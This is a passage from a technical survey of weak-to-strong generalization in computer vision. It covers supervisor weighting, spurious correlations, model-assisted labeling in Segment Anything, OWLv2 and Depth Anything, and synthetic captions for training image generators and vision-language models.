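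RAVEN seems to choose well among its supervisors. It usually gave the most weight to the best one and did slightly better on average than using that supervisor alone. But even a perfect choice among these three supervisors would have left 85% of the gap open, so the remaining problem is mostly the mistakes they share.

Most of RAVEN's gain over equal weights comes from learning the weights, which alone raised average PGR from 10.4% to 14.3%. The warm-up alone raised it only to 10.7%. On ImageNet-C, RAVEN reduced the types of damage with a negative PGR from 14 to 2, but it recovered more than about 5% of the gap on only two types, brightness and color saturation.

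RAVEN's main weakness is that it uses agreement among supervisors as a substitute for correctness. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the supervisors' combined prediction usually matches the best supervisor's, and that the best supervisor is the most confident. If most supervisors mistake dark stains for tumors, the student will learn the same mistake during the warm-up and then give less weight to any supervisor that disagrees.

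*Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that this problem has no general solution without correct labels. For linear students and squared error, it constructs two situations with identical images and weak labels but different correct answers. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one situation and the reverse in the other. Disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but can't reveal an error they all share. A small number of correct labels can determine which weights to use.

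Jeon and colleagues tuned every method on a separate tenth of the unfamiliar images but don't say whether they used correct labels to do so. If they did, all the students had some guidance that would be missing in practice.

The team acknowledges that supervisors differing only in their random seed are a poor model of a group of people, so it also tested more varied groups. With three different network designs as supervisors, average PGR was 3.3% for equal weights and 9.7% for RAVEN. With AlexNets trained on data from different cameras, hospitals or years, the averages were 5.5% and 10.5%.

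The clearest harm occurred in this last group. On iWildCam, supervisors averaging 53.8% accuracy produced a naive student that scored 48.4%, while RAVEN's student scored 56.0%. Using more varied supervisors did not raise RAVEN's PGR above the 16.1% it reached with different seeds, but the supervisors also differed in accuracy, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

All these supervisors were networks, which label any image, however strange. A person might notice that a slide looks unusual and decline to label it or ask for help, but people with the same training can share blind spots. The experiments don't test either possibility.

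### Water birds on land

A supervisor can also mislabel familiar kinds of image if their proportions change. The Waterbirds dataset places photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the training set, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. A classifier can therefore do well by using only the background, but such a classifier will label a duck in a forest a land bird. The link between background and label is a spurious correlation, in which a feature predicts the label in the training data but does not determine the correct label.

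Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when the supervisor's data and the student's data contain different shares of these exceptions. They call the exceptions the minority group. Their theory covers linear regression on the features of two pretrained models. In the simplest case, the supervisor and student represent the background in unrelated ways and there are plenty of weak labels. The student's gain is then proportional to:

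*b* + *D* × [(*t* − *ℓ*)² − (*u* − *ℓ*)²]

Here *ℓ* is the minority group's share of the labeled data the supervisor learned from, *u* is its share of the images the supervisor labels for the student, and *t* is its share of the test data. *b* is the number of feature dimensions the supervisor uses for the background, and *D* measures how far apart the two groups are in those dimensions. The gain shrinks as (*u* − *ℓ*)² grows.

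Suppose *b* is 1, *D* is 20, the supervisor learned from data with a 40% minority share, and the test data are balanced. If the minority share of the student's images is also 40%, the expression is 1 + 20 × 0.01 = 1.2. If it is 10%, the expression is 1 + 20 × (0.01 − 0.09) = −0.6, and the student does worse than its supervisor, even with unlimited weak labels.

The formula implies that when the supervisor is biased, giving the student balanced images makes it less accurate, even on a balanced test. If the supervisor learned from data with a 5% minority share, the expression is 5.05 when the student's images have the same share but only 1 when they are balanced. A plausible reason is that a supervisor that relies on the background is usually right when most birds are on the matching background. On balanced data half the birds are on the wrong background, so the supervisor mislabels many more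 images, and in the same way.

Balanced data still has an advantage. In the same theory, a student trained on balanced images makes errors of the same size on both groups, even when its supervisor was biased, as long as the two models represent the background differently.

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions with linear classifiers on five pretrained vision models, which gave ten supervisor-student pairs. Besides Waterbirds, they used BFFHQ (faces), ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object) and BG-COCO, a set of cats and dogs they built. They raised the minority share in the student's images and counted how many pairs changed in the predicted direction. The gain should rise when the supervisor is unbiased, because the student's minority share moves closer to the supervisor's, and fall when the supervisor is biased, because the two shares move apart.

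| Dataset | Misleading cue | Minority share in the biased data | Unbiased supervisor: gain rose | Biased supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land or water behind the bird | 5% | 10 of 10 pairs | 7 of 10 pairs |
| BFFHQ | Gender, when judging age | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Indoor or outdoor scene behind the animal | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Background behind the object | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

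The theory predicted the right direction in 68 of 80 comparisons. That is good support for a theory of regression applied to classification, although the comparisons are not independent because they reuse the same five models. The results for biased supervisors are the stronger evidence, since few people would have predicted them without the theory, whereas one would expect more varied training images to help when the supervisor is unbiased.

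Liu and colleagues measured the gain as the student's accuracy minus the supervisor's, without comparing it to a strong ceiling. Their results therefore show when the gain shrinks, but not what share of the gap between the supervisor and that ceiling remains.

### Retraining on the student's confident examples

To recover some of the lost gain, Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they keep only the images on which the student is most confident. They then retrain it on the weak labels for those images, with a loss that penalizes strong disagreement less heavily:

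loss = (1 − *p*^*q*) / *q*

Here *p* is the probability that the student gives to the weak label, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. If the student gives the weak label a 1% chance, cross-entropy is 4.6, while this loss with *q* = 0.7 is 1.4. It therefore pushes a confident student less strongly toward weak labels to which the student gives a low probability.

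The method improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. For the group on which the student did worst, the gain was 21% on Waterbirds and 3.8% on BFFHQ. On Waterbirds, the method improved average accuracy more than the confidence loss did.

With a biased supervisor, the student's most confident examples are almost all from the majority group, such as water birds on water, so the method doesn't work by finding the exceptions. The weak labels for these majority examples are nearly always right. Selecting them makes the student's data less balanced and therefore closer to the supervisor's, which should help according to the theory. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy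 lowered it by only 1 point.

The method does not require knowing which group each image belongs to. But its two settings, *q* and the share of images to keep, need tuning, and the team probably tuned them on balanced, correctly labeled images, which someone with only a biased supervisor would not have.

A filter can also learn from correct labels for a related task. In their text experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on one labeled question-answering benchmark and used it to select weak labels on others. On average, 98% of the labels it kept were correct. It worked less well when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. These image experiments include no comparable result, but correct labels from the original hospital or camera might be useful in the same way.

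### Specialists in place of one generalist

Another approach is to find supervisors that are familiar with the images. *Co-Supervised Learning* replaces a single supervisor with several specialists, each covering only part of the task. For ImageNet, Liu and Alahi trained two AlexNets on 500 classes each, then four on 250 each and eight on 125 each. The student was a linear probe on DINOv2.

Nobody tells the student which specialist is right for a given photograph, so it has to choose:

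1. The student first learns from a generalist that covers all 1,000 classes.
2. For each photograph, it picks the specialist whose label is closest to its own current prediction.
3. A filter discards labels that look doubtful. It checks each specialist's label against a student trained by that specialist alone, and that student's prediction against the main student's. A label stays only if both checks find rough agreement, meaning that the class is among the top three.
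4. The main student trains on the remaining labels, and the process repeats with a larger group of narrower specialists.

The student can benefit from a specialist even when its own answer is wrong. For example, it may get a bird's species wrong but still recognize that the photograph shows a bird, choose the bird specialist, and learn the species from the specialist's label.

If someone with the correct answers had assigned the photographs to specialists, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised label accuracy by more than five percentage points. The student's own assignments achieved about two-thirds of that gain. Part of the gain from perfect assignment is automatic, however, because choosing the right specialist out of eight narrows 1,000 classes to 125.

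PGR on ImageNet was more than 15% higher with eight specialists and the filter than with one generalist, for both hard and soft labels. Liu and Alahi also used DomainNet, with one specialist for each of its six styles. PGR improved there by 17% with hard labels and 14% with soft ones, and the filter helped in every case.

In these experiments, at least one specialist had always trained on the kind of image being labeled. Jeon and colleagues removed that advantage when they adapted the method to wildlife cameras, tissue slides and satellite images. Their specialists had trained on images from different cameras, hospitals or years, none of which were the source of the images they labeled. Average PGR was 12.5%, compared with 19.3% for RAVEN with the same number of supervisors. On ImageNet photographs, the specialists' PGR had been about 70%. Specialists are therefore most useful when at least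 one has trained on similar images, though the student must still identify which one.

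## Models that help label their own detection and segmentation data

Developers can also improve a supervisor's labels before the student sees them, by having people or other models check and correct them. They do this mostly for tasks where one image needs many labels. Object detection means drawing a box around every object in an image and naming it. Segmentation means marking the pixels that belong to each object, an area called a mask. Depth estimation means judging how far away each point in an image is.

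Detection, segmentation and depth estimation all need labels that are hard to produce by hand. Based on figures in *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023), annotators spent about a minute and a half on each mask in COCO, a standard dataset, and one photograph can contain a hundred objects. People can't label the depth of every pixel by hand, so researchers have relied on depth sensors and on software that compares several views of a scene, both of which make mistakes. Many developers therefore use a partly trained model to label data for its successor.

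Several of these students outperformed the model that labeled their data. But in most cases the student was no stronger than its labeler or also learned from human labels, so few of these results count as weak-to-strong generalization in the strict sense.

### The three stages of Segment Anything

The Segment Anything Model, or SAM, comes from Meta. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and SAM returns a mask of the object there without naming it. The team first trained SAM on public datasets and then used it to collect new masks in three stages, a process they call a data engine:

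1. Professional annotators clicked on objects, SAM drew the masks, and the annotators corrected them with more clicks or with a brush and eraser. The team retrained SAM six times on the new masks and moved from a small image encoder to a large one.
2. A detector found the objects it was most confident about, and the software filled in their masks. Annotators then added the objects it had missed, which were usually less prominent and took longer.
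3. SAM worked alone. It received a grid of 32 × 32 points on each image and proposed masks at every point. The software kept those that SAM rated as accurate and that barely changed when the cutoff for including a pixel moved slightly, and it removed duplicates.

| Stage | Images | New masks | Masks per image | Human time per hand-labeled mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted by SAM | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 20, rising to 44 | 34 seconds, falling to 14 |
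| Partly automatic | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 44, rising to 72 | 34 seconds |
| Fully automatic | 11 million | 1.1 billion | about 100 | none |

The last stage produced 99.1% of all the masks. Even at 14 seconds each, people would have needed more than four million hours to make that many. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) notes that even a single image takes a long time to label with SAM's help, because it contains so many objects.

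To check the automatic masks, the team had professional annotators correct all the masks in 500 random images, about 50,000 in total. It then compared each mask before and after correction using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two versions share divided by the total area they cover. IoU was above 90% for 94% of the masks. Earlier studies had estimated the IoU between two human annotators' masks at 85% to 91%.

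That comparison is biased in SAM's favor. The annotators started from SAM's mask and used SAM to edit it, so they had little reason to change a border that looked acceptable. Two people who outline the same object independently will differ more, even if both do well. The check is good evidence that the masks contained few obvious errors, but weaker evidence that they were as accurate as masks carefully drawn by people.

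A better test of the masks is how well a model performs after training on them. Mintun and colleagues trained one SAM model on the automatic masks alone and another on the masks from all three stages, then tested both on 23 other datasets. The model trained on automatic masks alone scored only about half a point lower in average IoU. The human-assisted masks therefore added little once the automatic ones existed, although SAM had to learn from the human-assisted masks before it could make the automatic ones.

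This process never trained a stronger student on a weaker model's uncorrected labels. In the first stage, larger versions of SAM learned from masks that smaller versions had helped to draw, but people had corrected those masks. In the last stage, nobody corrected the masks, but the model that produced them already used the large encoder, so the final SAM was no larger than its labeler.

### From drawing masks to checking them

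Later versions reduced the human work further. *SAM 2* (2024) extended the model to follow objects through video. Annotators first labeled every frame and later corrected only the frames where SAM 2 made mistakes. They also reviewed masks that SAM 2 had generated automatically, accepted the satisfactory ones and refined a sample of the failures. The team labeled its validation and test videos with the earlier frame-by-frame method to keep SAM 2's biases out of the scores.

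Researchers in specialized fields have adopted the same approach. For *SurgSLOT* (2025), a model for surgical video, one annotator labeled 200 instrument masks both by hand, at 3 a minute, and with a model's help, at 26 a minute. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (2026) uses pretrained vision models to propose boxes in aerial and satellite images and to choose which images people should label.

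SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and produces a mask for every matching object. Its training data comes from a pipeline in which other AI models do most of the checking. One model proposes phrases for an image, and SAM 3 proposes the masks. A second model then accepts or rejects each mask, and a third judges whether the masks cover every matching object. People correct the masks for images that fail this last check.

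At first people did all the verifying. Carion and colleagues then used those human judgments to train AI verifiers from Llama 3.2, a vision-language model, and found that they did about as well as people at both checks, or better. The team timed four ways of labeling food and drink images, a category that neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on. The times are seconds of human work for one phrase in one image:

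| Method | Average | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| People draw all masks | 90 | 236 | 71 |
| People correct SAM 3's masks | 86 | 205 | 70 |
| People verify, then correct | 50 | 207 | 30 |
| AI verifies, people correct | 23 | 152 | 6 |

SAM 3's proposals alone saved annotators almost no time. Annotation time fell when people checked masks as a separate step, and fell again when AI verifiers took over the checking. About 88% of the phrases named something that wasn't in the picture, and those phrases account for roughly six-sevenths of the total time saved. When the object was present, people still spent two and a half minutes per phrase. In video, a model's proposals slowed annotators down by 40%, though they also found 9% more objects.

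The verifiers can also improve SAM 3's output directly. The team's main score, out of 100, combines accuracy at recognizing whether an object is present with accuracy at outlining it. SAM 3 scored 54.0 alone and 62.3 with both verifiers correcting its output, which closed 44% of the gap to human annotators, who scored 72.8. A student trained on labels that pass these checks therefore also learns from information that SAM 3 lacks.

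Labels made entirely by AI did not replace human work at large scale. Carion and colleagues trained a lighter version of SAM 3 on existing public datasets and then added new data:

| Data added to the public datasets | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7 |
| Labeled and verified by AI only | 32.8 |
| Labeled with human checks and corrections | 45.5 |
| Both | 47.4 |

The AI-only labels added about two points to the score achieved with the human-checked labels. Part of the difference between the two kinds of data arose because the human-checked images were more like the test images. The AI system that made the labels scored 55.4, far above the student trained on them.

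The food and drink images gave a more favorable result. Carion and colleagues took a base model that had never trained on this category and trained copies of it on three versions of the labels: SAM 3's raw output, labels that had passed the AI verifiers, and labels that people had checked and corrected. Each copy also trained on an equal amount of human-checked data from other categories.

Raw pseudo-labels helped a little. The AI-verified labels helped much more, and with enough data they worked as well as the human-corrected ones. The student trained on them eventually outperformed the combined system of SAM 3 and verifiers that had made its labels. Carion and colleagues credit the human-checked data in the training mix. When they left it out, all three students did worse and the AI-verified labels fell further behind the human-corrected ones. So in a new category, AI verifiers can match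 human labeling without any human work on that category, if the student keeps training on good labels from elsewhere.

Meta released an update, SAM 3.1, in March 2026. It is faster because it tracks all the objects in a video jointly, but it does not change the labeling.

### Boxes from web captions

Unlike SAM's first version, a detector has to name the objects it finds, and some detectors accept any written query. In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) used one such detector, OWL-ViT, to label about ten billion web images to train a new series of models called OWLv2.

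The detector needed text queries telling it what to look for in each image. The team took these from the image's accompanying web text, using almost every sequence of up to ten words. The text "mallard on a lake" would yield "mallard" and "lake", along with useless fragments such as "mallard on a". The detector scored each query against each box and kept the best match, and the students trained on the resulting boxes as hard labels.

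The main test used the rare classes of LVIS, a dataset with more than a thousand kinds of object. Neither the labeler (the L/14 model in the first column) nor the students had trained on human-drawn boxes for these classes. The scores are average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and gives its correct boxes higher confidence than its wrong ones.

| Model size | OWL-ViT, no web boxes | Web boxes only | Web boxes, then human boxes for other classes |
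|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 (smaller than the labeler) | 20.6 | 29.6 | 36.2 |
| L/14 (same size) | 31.2 | 34.9 | 44.6 |
| G/14 (larger) | not tested | 37.5 | 47.2 |

The paper's abstract reports the increase from 31.2 to 44.6, but training on the labeler's boxes accounts for only 3.7 of those 13.4 points. The other 9.7 came after further training on human boxes, which covered only the common classes of LVIS. Minderer and colleagues suggest that learning about birds in general may still help a model find herons and mallards. They did not give the original labeler the same further training, so it is unclear how much of the 9.7 points it could also have gained.

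The students improved on the labeler only on certain tests. Across all LVIS classes, the L/14 student trained only on web boxes scored 33.5 and the G/14 student 33.7, both slightly below the labeler's 34.6. Minderer and colleagues suspect that web text labels unusual objects more reliably than common ones, since a page that mentions a mallard probably shows one, while the word "person" can appear beside almost any picture. But on 13 datasets from other fields, the L/14 student scored 53.0 and the labeler 48.4. Further training on the human boxes, the step that helped most on LVIS, reduced the student's score on those datasets to 50.1.

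The web text also made the labels better than the labeler's test score suggests. In the LVIS test, the labeler had to pick the right name from the full list of classes. On a web image, the accompanying text, written by people, often supplied the right name, and the labeler only had to find the matching object. The students therefore learned from labels made on an easier version of the task.

Minderer and colleagues also tested how strictly to filter the boxes. A confidence threshold of 0.1 left 5 billion images, 0.3 left 2 billion, and 0.7 left only 224 million. The 0.3 threshold worked well, but strict thresholds worked poorly. In their view, a strict filter keeps only examples that are easy for the labeler, so the student inherits its biases, while a looser one lets in more errors but also more variety. This fits the general pattern that students can average out scattered errors but not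 systematic ones. But a strict filter also leaves far fewer images, which could itself have hurt the students. For the final models, the team kept boxes above 0.1 in any image that had at least one above 0.3.

### Depth Anything and the student that learned nothing new

*Depth Anything* (2024) at first found no benefit from plain pseudo-labels in depth estimation. It trained a teacher on 1.5 million images with measured depth and used it to label 62 million others. A student of the same design, trained on both sets, was no better than a model trained on the original 1.5 million alone.

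The team's explanation is that the teacher and student had the same architecture and DINOv2 pretraining, so they tended to be right and wrong on the same images. Because the student would have made most of the teacher's predictions anyway, training on them taught it very little.

The solution was to make the student's task harder than the teacher's, as in Noisy Student. The teacher labeled a clean photograph, while the student received a version with distorted colors and blur. Half the time, the software also pasted a rectangle from another photograph into it. The team made a second change as well, adding a loss that keeps the student's features close to those of the original DINOv2 network. These are the average errors on six datasets that the models had not trained on, as a percentage of the true depth:

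| Training | Average error |
|---|---|
| Measured depth only | 18.0% |
| Plus plain pseudo-labels | 17.9% |
| Plus distorted inputs | 17.3% |
| Plus the DINOv2 loss | 16.7% |

With plain pseudo-labels, the error rose on three of the six datasets. Distorting the inputs reduced it on all six. Adding the DINOv2 loss helped nearly as much again, so almost half the total improvement came with a signal that does not depend on the teacher's labels. The team did not distort the measured images in the same way, so it is unclear whether the distortions would have helped without pseudo-labels.

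*Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) changed the labels that the teacher learns from. Real depth measurements have systematic errors. For example, sensors often misjudge glass, and models trained on their output make the same mistake. The new teacher was trained only on 595,000 computer-generated images, which come with the exact depth of every pixel, including those showing glass and thin wires. On a test with transparent surfaces, the first Depth Anything scored 53.5% and version 2 scored 83.6%. Version 2 also had a larger teacher, so the cleaner labels may not explain the whole difference.

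Computer-generated scenes look tidier than real ones and cover fewer situations, which creates a distribution shift. When Yang and colleagues trained several pretrained networks on such scenes alone, only the largest DINOv2 network gave satisfactory results on real photographs. They used that network as the teacher to label 62 million real photographs. The students trained only on these pseudo-labels, and the loss excluded the 10% of each image where student and teacher disagreed most.

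The team also built a new test, because the labels in existing tests contain the same sensor errors. It shows two points in a photograph and asks which one is closer, with people supplying the answers:

| Network size | Trained on generated images only | Trained on pseudo-labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 89.8% | 95.3% |
| Base | 92.9% | 97.0% |
| Large | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| Giant | 97.4% (the teacher) | 97.4% |

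This is ordinary knowledge distillation. The small students improved a lot and came close to their teacher's accuracy but did not exceed it. The student of the same size as the teacher matched it exactly on this test and was about as accurate on the older ones, even though the student had trained on 62 million real photographs and the teacher on none.

Later projects kept using generated images. *PanDA* (2024), which adapts Depth Anything to panoramas, found that a student trained only on pseudo-labels did better than one trained on exact labels for generated images. It suggests several possible reasons, including that the pseudo-labels were more numerous and belonged to real scenes. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) again trains its teacher only on generated images, but adjusts the teacher's depth maps to fit real measurements where these exist. The measurements correct the overall distances and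 the teacher provides the detail, so the teacher is no longer the only source of supervision.

### What a strict test would need

In a strict weak-to-strong experiment, the student must be stronger than its labeler and train only on the labeler's output. Calculating the performance gap recovered (PGR) also requires a strong ceiling, which is the student's performance when trained on correct labels for the same images.

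| Case | Student compared with labeler | Other labels in the student's training | Student trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, automatic masks only | Same size | None | None |
| SAM 3, food and drink | Weaker, because the labeler also had verifiers | Human-checked data from other categories | Approximate (human-corrected labels) |
| OWLv2 L/14, web boxes only | Same size and pretraining | None, but web text guided the labeler | None |
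| OWLv2 G/14, web boxes only | Larger, with different pretraining | None, but web text guided the labeler | None |
| Depth Anything | Same size and pretraining | Measured depth, a third of each batch | None |
| Depth Anything V2 | Smaller or the same size | None | None |

OWLv2's G/14 student comes closest to meeting the first two requirements. It outscored its labeler by 6.3 points on rare classes, but the L/14 student, which was no stronger than the labeler, gained 3.7 points from the same kind of data. More than half of the G/14 student's gain therefore probably comes from the web images and their text. The other 2.6 points could come from the G/14 model's size or its different pretraining. On the 13 datasets from other fields, the G/14 student beat the labeler by only 1.5 points while the L/14 student beat it by 4.6, so stronger students didn't reliably outscore their labeler by more.

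More images do not guarantee a gain either. SAM did about as well with a million automatically labeled images as with all 11 million. The benefit of extra data seems to depend on whether it adds something the labeler lacked, such as captions, a verifier's judgment or kinds of scene missing from the labeler's training.

SAM 3's food and drink experiment is the only one here that allows a rough estimate of performance gap recovered (PGR). The student trained on AI-verified labels outperformed its teacher and caught up with the student trained on human-corrected labels, which would put its PGR near 1. But it shared its base model with the model that proposed the masks, and half its training data had human-checked labels. A strict test would train a larger model on the same raw labels alone.

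For depth, the ceiling is also a problem, because the measured labels may be worse than the model's. Yang and colleagues trained one model on the depth labels supplied with DIML, a set of real images, and another on their teacher's pseudo-labels for the same images. The model trained on the supplied labels scored 80.2% on the two-point test, and the one trained on pseudo-labels scored 89.7%. A PGR that used the lower-scoring model as its ceiling would be meaningless. Computer-generated scenes would avoid this problem because their depth labels are exact. A small network could label new generated scenes for a larger one, and a second copy of the larger network could train on the exact labels for the same scenes to set the ceiling.

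## Captioning models that write training text for stronger models

Vision-language models and image generators learn mostly from pictures paired with text from the same web page, and much of that text doesn't describe the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the example of a picture of a white bathtub whose text begins "now at victorian plumbing.co.uk". Text that does describe the picture usually names the main subject and leaves out the background, the colors and the number of objects. Betker and colleagues suspect that this is why image generators often ignore parts of a prompt.

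A captioning model can write better training text than the text collected from the web. If the captioner is weaker than the model trained on its captions, the setup resembles weak-to-strong training. But most of these experiments compare the new captions with web text, so a gain may show only that the captions were better than very poor labels. Researchers have to score the student and the captioner on the same test to find out whether the student surpassed the captioner.

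### BLIP's captioner and filter

Researchers at Salesforce trained BLIP, a vision-language model from 2022, on web text that an earlier version of the model had cleaned up:

1. They trained a first model on noisy web pairs and a smaller set of human captions.
2. They made two copies and tuned both on COCO's human-written captions. One copy became a captioner, and the other became a filter that judges whether a text matches an image.
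3. The captioner wrote a new caption for every web image. The filter then discarded both web texts and new captions that didn't match.
4. They trained a new model on the remaining pairs and the human captions.

The team also used each tool alone on a collection of 14 million images to separate their effects. Retrieval is the share of test photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how closely the wording of the model's captions matches that of human ones.

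| Treatment of the web text | Retrieval | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 127.8 |
| Filter only | 79.1% | 128.2 |
| Captioner only | 79.7% | 128.9 |
| Both | 80.6% | 129.7 |

New captions helped more than filtering did, and using both gave roughly the sum of the two gains. Training longer on the original web text did not produce the same improvement.

Retrieval was better when the captioner chose its words with some randomness than when it always wrote its most likely caption (80.6% versus 79.6%), even though the filter rejected more of the random captions (25% versus 19%). The most likely caption tends to be a stock phrase, so the new model learns little from it. A more surprising caption can add information if the filter catches the mistakes.

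The filter has to make different mistakes from the captioner. When the two shared most of their weights during tuning, the filter rejected only 8% of the captions, and the new model did worse.

The caption scores also allow a rough comparison between the new model and its captioner, because the captioner (the first model after tuning on COCO) was nearly the same as the model in the table's first row. The new model probably surpassed its captioner slightly, but it was no larger and had also learned from COCO's human captions.

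### Why a dull caption can help

OpenAI's captioner wrote "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor" for the bathtub image. The caption leaves out most of the room, but it pairs the word "bathtub" with a picture of one, which the plumbing company's text does not.

The captioner can write cleaner captions even though it learned from similar web text, because advertisements and stray remarks are mostly random errors that training averages out. Betker and colleagues also suggest that recaptioning works as a kind of averaging. Tuning on a few good captions then teaches the captioner to describe what is visible. A stronger model can learn from the cleaner text, even if the captioner misses details that the stronger model could recognize.

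But a captioner also repeats the same patterns across the whole dataset. If it never names bird species, recaptioning a billion images with it removes those names from all the captions.

### Captions for image generators

To test how synthetic captions affect image generation, Betker and colleagues trained three identical image generators on the same pictures. One used only the original text, one used 95% short synthetic captions, and one used 95% long, descriptive synthetic captions. They scored each generated image by the similarity between its CLIP embedding and the prompt's.

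Both generators trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the one trained on original text when prompted with the original web text, and much better when given descriptive prompts. The team also compared blends with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive captions. Higher shares were always better, and the 65% blend fell so far behind that the team dropped it midway. OpenAI used the 95% blend for DALL-E 3, the image generator it released in 2023.

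The captioner works from CLIP's image embeddings, so a CLIP-based score may favor the details in its captions. DALL-E 3 also beat its predecessor when people judged the images, but Betker and colleagues warn that it had many improvements besides the new captions.

They conclude that "there is no downside to using synthetic captions" in training image generators. A larger recaptioning project found one. Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, used a captioner built on an eight-billion-parameter language model to rewrite the text for about 1.3 billion images. They trained image generators on different blends and measured FID, the statistical distance between generated images and real photographs. Lower is better:

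| Share of original text in training | FID, short human prompts | FID, detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32.5 | 36.2 |
| 75% | 31.3 | 32.7 |
| 50% | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| 0% | 37.6 | 27.8 |

With short prompts, the generator trained only on recaptions produced less realistic images than the one trained on original text. It did better only with detailed prompts, which the same captioner had written. Those prompts favor a generator trained on the captioner's style, so the results on them overstate the general benefit of recaptioning.

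DALL-E 3 works best with text like its training captions, so OpenAI uses GPT-4 to expand a user's short request into a detailed description. In an automated test of prompt following, this raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%.

### Lost names and invented details

Li and colleagues' captioner turned "Western Kingbird" into "a small, gray and yellow bird". To measure the effect of such captions on recognition, they trained CLIP models on different blends. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval in both directions on COCO:

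| Share of original text | ImageNet | Finding the caption for an image | Finding the image for a caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 53.0% | 34.1% |
| 10% | 58.4% | 60.9% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 42.7% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 61.5% | 42.2% |
| 100% | 69.7% | 57.3% | 37.7% |

Training on recaptions alone nearly halved ImageNet accuracy. Part of the drop is probably due to names that the recaptions leave out, since many ImageNet classes are particular animals and breeds. Text length also matters, because the recaptions were about five times as long as the original text, while zero-shot classification uses short phrases. Restoring 10% of the original text recovered two-thirds of the lost accuracy. For retrieval, a mixture of recaptions and original text worked better than either alone.

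The best mix of original and synthetic captions therefore depends on the student's task. OpenAI could use 95% synthetic captions because another model rewrites the prompts, and OpenAI's similarity score probably gives little weight to rare names. Li and colleagues chose 80% original text for a model that has to recognize a kingbird.

Some captioners leave out names because their training datasets replace specific details with general terms, as Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) report in *CapsFusion*. One such dataset reduces a sentence about Justin Timberlake at a festival in Franklin, Tennessee, to "pop artist performs at the festival in a city". Multimodal models trained only on synthetic captions stopped improving early, sometimes got worse with more data, and described famous people and places in generic terms.

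An ordinary captioning test can miss this loss. With 10 million training pairs, a model trained on synthetic captions had a CIDEr score of 102.5 on COCO, against 75.1 for one trained on web text. On TextCaps, where captions must include text visible in the image, the synthetic captions led to a score of 42.3 and the web text to 46.4. Training on a mix of the two gave 90.5 on COCO, worse than synthetic captions alone, but 51.7 on TextCaps, better than either alone.

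Yu and colleagues did better by having a language model merge each image's web text and synthetic caption into one sentence, without access to the image. Scores rose to 107.7 on COCO and 56.3 on TextCaps. The merging model was trained on a million examples written by ChatGPT, so this gain also depended on a stronger model.

Captioners also invent details. OpenAI's captioner often made up the species of a plant in a botanical drawing, even when the correct name was printed in the picture. Betker and colleagues blame these captions for DALL-E 3's unreliability at drawing particular species. They also attribute its trouble with instructions such as "to the left of" to the captioner's unreliable descriptions of position. They did not test either explanation by retraining DALL-E 3 with corrected captions, but we would expect both problems if students inherit systematic errors from their teachers.

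Better captioners can reduce the problem. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that a model trained on 20 million captions from a captioner designed to invent fewer details did at least 3.8% better on average than models trained on other caption sets of the same size. The sets may have differed in other ways, so the drop in invented details may not explain the whole gain.

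### Several rounds of self-captioning

A model can also rewrite its own training text to train a successor. In *VILA²*, Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) first trained a vision-language model on web text, then tuned it on a smaller set of carefully prepared questions and answers. This model wrote long captions for its training images, and the team trained a new model of the same design on both the captions and the original text. The new model then wrote the captions for the next round.

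The table gives the average of the eight benchmark scores for each round, and accuracy on a separate test of spatial relations:

| Model | Average of eight benchmarks | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 61.6 | 73.5% |
| Round 1 | 63.0 | 75.1% |
| Round 2 | 63.2 | 76.8% |
| Round 3 | 63.4 | 77.4% |
| Round 4 | 63.3 | not tested |

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement in the average came in the first round, and the fourth added nothing. People who compared captions for invented details also saw no improvement after the third round. Scores on the spatial test had not leveled off by then, so the point at which improvement stops depends partly on what the test measures.

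Each model in this table learned from captions by the model in the row above, and in the first three rounds the students surpassed their captioners on shared measures. Extra training on the original data gave almost no benefit, so training time does not explain the gains. But student and captioner were the same size, and every student also received the carefully prepared questions and answers. Fang and colleagues describe the method as carrying knowledge from that small, high-quality set back into the much larger pretraining data.

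The choice of text mattered here too. When the team asked for brief descriptions, the recaptions averaged 90 words and brought no notable improvement. In a test of whether models report objects that aren't there, the original model scored 84.2, a model trained on recaptions without the matching web text scored 81.0, and one trained on both scored 85.0. Adding the web text therefore seems to have offset some of the effect of the captioner's errors on the student.

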